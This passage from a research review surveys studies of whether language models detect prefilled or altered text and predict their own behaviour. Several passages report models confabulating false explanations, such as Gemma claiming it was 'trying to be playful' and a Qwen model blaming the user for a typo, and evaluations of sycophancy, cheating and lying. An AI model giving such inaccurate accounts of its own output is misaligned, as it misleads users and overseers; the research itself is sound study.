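The network's only evidence about who chose the token is how improbable the token was. The strength of that evidence depends on how an outsider would choose. Suppose an experimenter chooses the word on half of all trials, picking soup, rice and bread equally often, and the sampler chooses it on the other half. If the word is "bread", the probability that the experimenter chose it is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.09), or 79%. If it is "soup", the probability is 33%. If the experimenter instead picked words with the model's own probabilities, the word would give no evidence about who chose it.

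The probability of interference also depends on temperature. For "bread", it rises from 79% to 95% at T = 0.5 and falls to 64% at T = 2. At T = 0 the sampler would always draw "soup", so "bread" would prove interference. A model without access to its temperature therefore can't properly judge whether an odd word came from interference, even if it can work out the word's probability exactly.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

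G. and Lindsey tested whether a model's output probabilities depend on who wrote the text, without asking the model anything. Their main result is that a post-trained model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. The medians given earlier for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0.02 nats on its own chat and 1.74 on web text, differ by much more, but they also reflect the difference in format between chat and web text.

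For a cleaner comparison, five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own turn. Each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on those. The pattern held when all five wrote as pirates or as scientists.

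The gap grew with model size. It was absent or slightly reversed in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The headline ratio therefore doesn't apply to models with about 2 billion parameters.

The effect also depended on training. The base version of OLMo 3 32B had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After training on example conversations, its entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting, and training on tasks with checkable answers widened it slightly. The first two of these stages use fixed texts, so the effect can evidently develop without training the model on text it has just generated.

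G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. But a model could have lower entropy on its own replies without representing who wrote them, because those replies may lead into phrases whose endings it can easily predict. The model's internal states provide better evidence. G. and Lindsey found directions in those states that track surprise and entropy, and the directions for the model's own replies were nearly unrelated to those for replies by a small Qwen model in the same format. The network therefore processes the two kinds of replies differently, although the difference could reflect their style or quality.

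### How one token changes the next distribution

One possible cause of the lower entropy is that unsurprising tokens make later distributions narrower and surprising ones make them wider. To test this, G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token distribution in a fixed context, then appended a token of a chosen rank in that distribution and measured the entropy at the following position. In one example, the top-ranked token was "were", and less likely alternatives included "lived" and "built". They tried 20 ranks in each of 20 chat contexts and 50 passages of web text.

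What matters is how far the token's surprise S departs from H, its expected value at T = 1. The results fitted a roughly straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β.

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right, the relative excess surprise, is zero for a token exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the change that occurs without any. In the lunch example, where H is 0.83 nats, the equation gives these values if a is 0.2 (an invented figure, like the two values of β):

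| Token | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| rice | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| bread | 2.41 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 1.06 |

G. and Lindsey found that *a* was similar for a base model on web text, a post-trained model on web text and the same post-trained model in a chat, but β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat. The chat setting therefore added a narrowing that happened whatever the token, without making the model more sensitive to surprise. They took the chat measurements at the start of a reply, so part of that narrowing may be typical of openings.

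Swapping a token changes the meaning of the text as well as the token's surprise, and a sentence may have more ways to continue after "built" than after "were". G. and Lindsey therefore also changed the model's internal states without changing the text. They averaged the states over tokens with similar surprise, then pushed the model's states towards each average in the lower half of the network. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise, by roughly as much as the surprise values differed.

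Pushing towards the averages for entropies spanning a range of 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The two tests used pushes of different strengths in different layers, so their results are not exactly comparable. Still, the network evidently keeps a record of how unlikely the latest token was, and that record affects what it does next.

### Falling entropy as evidence of temperature

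If surprise has this effect, entropy should drift when the temperature isn't 1, because average surprise then differs from entropy. In the lunch example, with a = 0.2 and β = 0, entropy would fall by about 7% at the next step if T = 0.5 and rise by about 6% if T = 2.

G. and Lindsey observed this drift in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, using 20 continuations of web text at each temperature. Entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. Because this was a base model, the drift doesn't depend on post-training. It also shows that temperature affects the stored states, though only through the sampled words. A model with access to its record of recent surprise might be able to report whether its tokens had been more predictable than they should be.

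The level of entropy alone would be a poor guide to temperature. If β is −0.1, as in the last column of the table, entropy falls by about 4% per step even at T = 2, so falling entropy in a chat is not a sign of low temperature. Entropy also changes for other reasons, such as when the text becomes predictable. When an assistant's entropy is close to zero at most positions, expected and actual surprise hardly differ there. G. and Lindsey did not test whether any model could use the drift to report its temperature.

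### Asking whether a reply was prefilled

A prefill can conflict with what a model was about to write even if every sentence in the prefill is sensible. When G. and Lindsey let Llama choose a food to write about, it chose the same one far more consistently over 50 attempts than its base version did. If they prefilled the reply with "Haggis is", the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried. The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the prefill gave it a topic when it had not already chosen one.

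They also told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of prefilling, and end with an explicit verdict. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, its probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values stored at the user's tokens with those from a different request. For example, when a prefilled answer about haggis followed "Think of a food", they substituted the keys and values from "Describe haggis". The probability of a "prefilled" verdict dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They also took answers that Llama had written freely and substituted the keys and values from a request for a different topic. Llama then wrongly reported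 a prefill in all eight areas, at least for some timings of the swap.

The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the analysis began, so the answer and its stored states were unchanged. The verdict must therefore come from comparing the answer, on demand, with what is stored at the user's tokens.

G. and Lindsey interpret those stored states as the model's intended topic, but the substituted states also carry the words "Describe haggis". A reader who saw that request would suspect interference if the essay below it were about pizza, but not if it were about haggis. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on the version of the user's turn available to later positions, but not that the model used a plan. Swapping only the upper layers, where a plan is more likely to be and the words matter less, would be a better test.

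The network has a working record of surprise, but attention does not retrieve a surprise signal for the verdict. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap on each layer's attention output into two parts, one along the directions that track surprise and entropy and the other containing everything else. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. This test does not rule out that a later layer expresses the result of the comparison along the surprise directions.

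The model's explanations don't describe this process well. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the opening was "more poetic than my usual tone". Style may have contributed, but the swap changed verdicts even when the style of the answer stayed the same.

### Inserted words and injected concepts

In a related test on Claude models, Lindsey left the user's words unchanged. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. In the next turn, he asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologized and called the word an accident.

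He then repeated the conversation while adding a vector for "bread" to the model's states at the tokens of the original sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now often said that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. This did not happen when Lindsey added a vector for a different word, or when he added the "bread" vector after the answer, during the follow-up question. The model could still copy the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

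Lindsey concludes that the model checks its answer against a prediction it had stored earlier. The controls make this more convincing than swapping the whole request, but they don't rule out another explanation. The vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" would be a natural response when the model reconsidered it. The model might still copy the sentence correctly even if the vector had changed how it interpreted the sentence.

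The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the network. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 directly about injected thoughts, the best layer was about two thirds of the way up, and injecting there did not change the model's answer about the inserted word. Detecting injected thoughts and judging inserted words therefore probably use different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect on inserted words, but many older Claude models showed some.

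### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

A model may also abandon a prefill without identifying it as one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures abandonment and identification separately. The researchers collected harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and let the model continue. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

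Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. Wang and colleagues didn't let it reason before making these judgments. With the most helpful prompt they tried, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

Models often detected an insertion or resisted it, but not both. When the insertion was the start of a direct answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed its argument in 28% of cases, and returned to its own preference without flagging it in 12%. When the insertion was an entire earlier turn, these figures were 4% and 28%. Across models, the rates of detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

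Flagging and resisting the inserted reasoning also depended on different cues. Claude models were much more likely to flag the reasoning when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had little effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. A model that returns to its usual choice may just be giving the answer it would give in any conversation, so resistance is weak evidence that it noticed anything.

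Even correct detection can rest on superficial cues. In one set of programming transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for classifying the messages as not its own, and removing the tags changed its classifications. Some models were also more likely to classify successful work as their own than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 classified most of its own successful programming transcripts as not its own.

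In a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 2,772 test items, built from existing conversations in which they had replaced some assistant turns. Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced turns from originals, with an AUROC of 0.80. The originals came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written those either. The score therefore measures how well a model spots a turn that doesn't fit, which an outside reader could also do.

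When Wang and colleagues asked the models to continue these conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned unprompted that a turn was not theirs, and only rarely. In a published example, Opus 4.5 disowned turns in which the assistant had boasted about committing fraud. A model trained to refuse to help with fraud has good reason to reject those turns, whoever wrote them.

### Reacting without reporting

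*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested spontaneous reports with a much cruder intervention. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf". Cetoli ran about 10,000 trials on each of 19 open-weight models and had three other models classify the replies.

In every model, average surprise was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher for tokens after a replacement than for tokens in an undisturbed answer. Yet fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Remarks that a word was out of place were more common, appearing in 1% to 46% of replies depending on the model. Their frequency did not correspond to the size of the rise in surprise. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, which remarked on it most often, had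 a rise of only 0.18 nats.

The rise in surprise is not very informative on its own, because any predictor becomes less certain when the text is damaged. The test also makes reporting unusually hard, because the program kept replacing words while the model commented on them. One attempt to describe the problem therefore came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

Some failures to report a substitution are reasonable. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Treating a stray word as a slip makes sense if the model cannot distinguish an inserted word from an unlucky sample. Other replies gave explanations that could not be true. After the program inserted "scarf", Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful". A Qwen model blamed the user for a typo that appeared only in its own answer.

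Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large open-weight models directly whether their reasoning had been changed. They altered half of the reasoning chains and warned the models about possible changes. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when they had deleted the last half of the reasoning. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

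The models were about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they apparently did not use any special knowledge of their own output. They could, however, recognize text that did not belong. When Napa and colleagues told the models that one irrelevant step had been added to their reasoning, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They identified a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time.

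### When models correct an error and when they build on it

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates three ways a model can respond to a wrong step in its context, using the false statement that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. The model may continue with correct reasoning about mitochondria, explicitly correct the statement, or accept it and give the wrong answer.

Early work concentrated on the third response. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly said no, and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When checked in separate conversations, ChatGPT recognized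 67% of its false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 87%.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the mistaken "no" was the model's most likely token. A mechanism that responds only to surprising tokens would have had little to detect. Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to reason before answering helped much more, though they could still build on a mistake in that reasoning.

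Inserted errors are different because the model would rarely have made them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning was made to begin with simple mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning ended in a wrong result. They corrected the reasoning itself in fewer than 6%. The far smaller Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked in 43% of cases, and in 82% on harder problems.

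Phan and colleagues describe the R1 models' behaviour as hidden self-correction, but the models could instead have solved the problem again when writing the final answer. The effect persisted when the researchers hid the original question, which makes this second explanation less likely. However, the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for the models to solve it again.

Recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On the same school problems, the reported figures imply that a wrong chain of reasoning led to a right final answer 5% to 11% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard, whereas Phan and colleagues inserted errors into easy problems too. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on inserted errors did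 not teach models to correct their own, even when the inserted errors covered a range of plausible mistakes.

If a model's own errors have too little surprise to stand out, the model needs another way to find them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

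Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its earlier stated confidence was a much better predictor (0.74), and its internal state just after the answer was better still. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model evaluates its answer again once the answer is complete, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

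They also argue, too strongly, that token probabilities alone could never reveal an error, because the chosen answer always has the highest probability. That probability may still be only 0.3, and token probabilities were slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence at predicting whether its first answers were right.

Gemma often detected errors that it could not fix. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of these changes produced a right answer. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's internal state after the answer weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61).

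Checking a finished answer may be easier than noticing an error while writing it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors by Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2% of errors by the other models.

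Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%. The models went on to correct the error 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the stated confidence was 95%. They could therefore act on doubt that someone else had written into their text, even though they rarely expressed doubt themselves. Placing the same 10% after a correct step made them abandon good reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 points. Errors also do more damage near the end of a chain of reasoning than at the beginning, according to *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025).

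## Predicting one's own token probabilities better than another model can

A model may notice an odd word just because it knows the language well. To show special knowledge of its own probabilities, it has to predict them better than another model can. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no sign of this in 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. An earlier study of fine-tuned models did find this advantage, and studies from 2026 have found evidence both for and against it.

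### Comparing a model's answers with its probabilities

Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between two strings in two ways. The first, the direct preference, is the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the strings. In the lunch example, "soup" has a probability of 0.67 and "rice" 0.24, so the direct preference for "soup" is ln(0.67 / 0.24), or about 1.

To measure the prompted preference, the experimenters list the two words as options 1 and 2 and ask the model which is the better continuation. Suppose the model gives "1", meaning soup, a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2.20. Models often favour an option for its position, so the experimenters ask again with the order reversed. If soup now gets 0.6 and the other word 0.4, the logarithm is 0.41. The prompted preference is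 the average of the two logarithms, 1.30.

The two preferences don't have to be equal, but it matters whether they rise and fall together over hundreds of items, which a correlation measures. Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's answers and its own probabilities, and between those answers and every other model's probabilities.

To allow for the fact that similar models agree anyway, they also measured the similarity of any two models by correlating their direct preferences. In simplified form, their analysis fits

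correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × (1 if A is B, otherwise 0).

If models have privileged access, c should be positive. The comparison is demanding because the 21 models included versions of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points. The direct preferences of these versions were so similar that a pair of them was statistically indistinguishable from a model paired with itself.

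Song and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, and analysed the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Answers correlated slightly better with the probabilities of more similar models, with an increase in similarity from 0.5 to 1 adding 0.05 to the expected correlation (b = 0.10). Being the same model gave no further advantage. After accounting for similarity, the correlation was 0.05 higher between unrelated models than between a model and itself. This probably doesn't mean that models are worse at reporting their own probabilities, since a linear fit may overstate how much the last bit of similarity helps.

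In the other experiment, models had to choose between two next words, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Privileged access should be easier to detect with nonsense, because there is no right answer that would make all models agree. The result was the same for all four kinds of text, and when the analysis included only the largest models.

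This is good evidence that a model's judgements about language don't draw on its own probabilities in any special way. It is weaker evidence about what models could report, because the questions were about English, such as which sentence is better. A model could be able to report that it was likely to write the worse sentence and still answer such a question correctly. The low correlations also made any advantage hard to detect.

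### Self-training and cross-training

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own behavior. A typical question gives the model a list of animals and asks what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to continue the list. The correct answer is the second character of the model's actual continuation. Asking for a property of the reply prevents the model from answering by just continuing the list. The model also had to answer without written reasoning.

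Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own replies (self-training). They also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first (cross-training). If the examples contain everything there is to know about the first model's replies, both models should predict them equally well.

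Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. On six datasets held out of training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it 36.6% of the time. Because the advantage went both ways, it can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

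Binder and colleagues then changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore didn't come just from facts about itself that it had memorized in the first round of training.

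The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Self-trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. They learned to predict whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but other models could learn this too. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Self-training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that resembled the training task.

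### Matching the spread of behaviour

One of Binder and colleagues' results comes close to testing whether a model can report its own probabilities. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A perfectly calibrated model, asked repeatedly for the second character of its hypothetical reply, would answer "a" and "e" in those proportions.

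Training used only the reply each model gives at temperature 0, so it gave the models no information about these proportions. Yet on the animal task, Llama's average deviation from the true proportions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 with self-training, but only to 21.3 with cross-training. GPT-4o showed similar gains for various properties, though the effect was weaker for Llama outside the animal task.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out partway through the network what it would say, then computing the property in the remaining layers. This is the recomputing described earlier. If the intermediate result is a whole distribution over animals, converting each animal to its second letter would preserve the spread without any training on the spread. Self-simulation would also explain the failures on reviews and stories, since a single pass through the network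 can't simulate a reply of several hundred tokens.

However, the model never stated a probability in this experiment. A single answer of "a" doesn't tell a user whether "a" had a 70% or a 95% chance. The user would have to ask many times and count the answers, and could learn more by asking for the animal itself.

### What a self-advantage shows

Another possible explanation for these results is that training taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the simpler question of what the second letter of the next animal is. Llama would then predict its own answers well because it arrives at the same animal both times. The test with altered behaviour can't exclude this explanation, because training that changes the animal also changes the answer to the simpler question. The report would still be accurate and depend on the model's own computation, but the model would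 not need to represent that the question was about itself.

Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models are. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, among other things, so GPT-4o may predict Llama's behavior poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A model very similar to Llama, trained on Llama's answers, might predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does.

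The significance of these comparisons depends on how similar the two models are. A model could never show an advantage over an exact copy of itself, because the copy would predict equally well. Comparing a model with a near-twin tests whether its reports follow the small differences between them. Song and colleagues' results suggest that they don't, at least for models that haven't been trained to predict themselves. Comparing it with a different model tests whether running this particular network gives information that is hard to get from examples of its behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

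Lindsey takes a position between the two. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. He doesn't think this shows that the model is aware of how it processes anything. He would call such predictions self-modelling or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

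Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction. They agree that the advantage in Binder and colleagues' experiments meets the condition of privileged access, but they think introspection also requires second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations. They point out that judging the sentiment of a sentence also uses internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. A model that reruns its usual computation and reads off a letter may be doing the same kind of thing.

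These problems are worse in studies that have no outside predictor. In one such study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three categories its internal balance between the two beliefs fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time on one version of the task. A simple classifier was right 50% of the time, although it received only the starting vectors for words such as "France" and "Rome", not the conflicting prompt.

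Singh and colleagues also reworked the experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. They shuffled the labels so that the internal direction behind the new ones had no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label. The models had apparently been predicting the meaning of the sentences.

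### Later words and considered choices

*Looking Inward* left open whether, without training, models can predict themselves better than other models can. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that, without such training, models predicted themselves better on average across four tasks than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model predicts a given word of its reply, from the first to the tenth, without writing the reply out. Llama 3.3 70B scored 60.4% on this task and Hermes 4 405B scored 38.2%. The other tasks involve ethical dilemmas, working out which version of a question led to a given reply, and writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model must guess a secret word.

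The comparison did not adjust for similarity, so the same objection applies. The objection is particularly strong in the clue task, because two copies of a model share associations with or without self-knowledge.

The dilemma task avoids some of these problems by comparing a model with itself. The target is the average probability the model gives each option after reasoning, over ten attempts. Answering without reasoning, GPT-5.2 came much closer to this target when asked to predict it than when simply asked to choose an option. *Me, Myself, and π* takes this as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

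But asking a model to predict its considered choice may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. The paper's own analysis of Qwen3-32B gives some evidence for this. Under the prediction prompt, attention in one late layer was spread more evenly over the text, and copying that pattern into the direct-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's leaning. The paper suggests that this wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A better test would check whether the prediction fits the model's own considered choice better than it fits another model's.

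*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found a self-advantage, but in explanations. A separate model predicted a target model's behaviour using an explanation written either by the target or by a model from another family. The target's own explanations helped more, in every model family and even when the other explainer was stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the target's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared for the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

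### How an edited prompt would change the answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the cross-training test on a much wider range of behaviour. They looked for odd replies in real user conversations and measured which edits to the prompt made the behaviour more or less common. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". In the test, the model received its own transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

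Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained in two versions, one on 23,944 such examples about itself and one on the same number about the other model. The self-trained model did not beat the cross-trained one in either direction. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the transcript.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, which might hide any advantage it has over other models. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions were no better.

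The null result is puzzling because Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower setting, where the edit removed a hint planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a model must learn the general patterns in the data before any private signal can help. Because the examples are so varied, 23,944 may be too few for a model to learn those patterns.

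Results for a related task depend on the pair of models. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen could outperform Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour, so general ability outweighed any advantage Llama had in predicting itself. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

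Large models make such mistakes too, at least without special training. Zeng and colleagues added a misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked beforehand whether the statement would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

### How often a model does something

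Zeng and colleagues also asked models for probabilities directly. Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solution to a programming problem would use any of a list of common built-in functions. It answered 0.92 because one of these functions was the standard way to solve the problem, but only one of its five sampled solutions used any of them. Five samples give only a rough estimate, but the standard error of about 0.18 is too small to explain the gap. The model had based its answer on how programmers usually solve the problem, which differs from how it usually solves it.

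*Strangers to Themselves* examined self-reported rates on a larger scale, with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation covers many situations, and a good self-report should be higher for situations where the model misbehaves more. The average correlation between reported and actual rates was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions.

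The additional accuracy was not specific to the model. When the same models saw the same questions but estimated the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Averaging other models' estimates of their own behaviour gave a higher correlation, 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by 0.15 when it had only a description to go on.

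In some evaluations, all models found the same situations difficult, so self-knowledge could give a model little advantage in predicting its own behavior. In others, such as those that test whether an agent follows company policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Failing to predict themselves better than another model could is stronger evidence against self-knowledge in these evaluations, although the models saw only the opening of what could become a long interaction.

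### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they asked models to predict, whether they trained them to do it, and whom they compared them with.

| Study | What the model predicts | Trained for it | Outside predictor | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Which of two strings is better | No | Near-identical and other models | None |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short reply | Yes | A different model, cross-trained | 13 to 17 points for the main pair |
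| *Me, Myself, and π* | Later words, choices and other tasks | No | Different models | Yes, on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes behaviour | Yes | A different model, cross-trained | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit changes an answer | Yes | A different model, cross-trained | In one pair |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates of behaviour across situations | No, in the main tests | Other models' answers about themselves | Negligible |

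Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models were asked to predict. A network computes the next word of a reply in a single pass, so training can teach it to use that result in a report, but no single pass computes a rate of sycophancy across hundreds of conversations. *Strangers to Themselves* gives this explanation for why its fine-tuning improved the kinds of predictions the models had practised but not others. Predicting the effect of an edit to a prompt is an intermediate case. The model would have to run both versions of a long prompt internally and compare the results, and it is much easier to judge from the text whether the edit looks important.

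This fits the pattern in *Looking Inward*, where the same models had an advantage on short replies but none on sycophancy. It doesn't fit two other results. Song and colleagues used targets that the network computes directly and found no advantage, though they neither trained the models nor asked about the models' own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* found an advantage on some long-range tasks, but its comparison could not rule out similarity as the explanation.

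Training seems to matter for short replies, since Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly without it. But training isn't sufficient, because Karvonen and colleagues used nearly as many examples and found no advantage.

Model size may explain part of the difference between those two studies. In Binder and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage over a cross-trained model, while Llama 70B and GPT-4o had a large one. Karvonen and colleagues ran their cross-training test only on models with 8 billion parameters. But size alone doesn't produce an advantage. Song and colleagues found none among their largest models. *Strangers to Themselves* found that the self-reports of frontier models were not detectably more accurate than those of small ones (a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17).

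## Summarizing the full range of possible answers

Predicting one property of a reply tells a user little about what else the model might have answered. A fuller self-report would list every answer the model might give and how likely each one is. Asked for Australia's capital, a model could write, "Probably Canberra, but possibly Sydney." *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether 20 open-weight models can write such sentences about factual questions.

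### Scoring a sentence against a distribution

A sentence such as "probably Canberra" contains no numbers to compare with the true probabilities. Kirchhof and colleagues get round this by asking what a reader could predict from it. A perfect summary S would tell a reader as much about the model's next answer B as a large set of its actual answers, A₁ to A_N:

p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, A_N).

To test this, they sample 50 answers to a question at T = 1 and have the same model write a summary. They then sample a fresh answer, such as "The capital is Canberra", and hide one word. A judge model, Qwen2.5 7B, predicts the hidden word twice, once with the summary in its prompt and once with the 50 answers. The score is the distance between the two predictions, so lower is better. They repeat this for each word of 50 fresh answers, skipping very common words, and average over 1,000 questions from each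 of three collections.

Suppose the model names Canberra 75% of the time and Sydney 25%, and a judge that has read the 50 answers predicts the hidden city with those probabilities. The table shows invented examples of what the judge might predict from three different summaries. The distance in the table is the total variation distance. Kirchhof and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which gives the same result if any two different words count as equally far apart.

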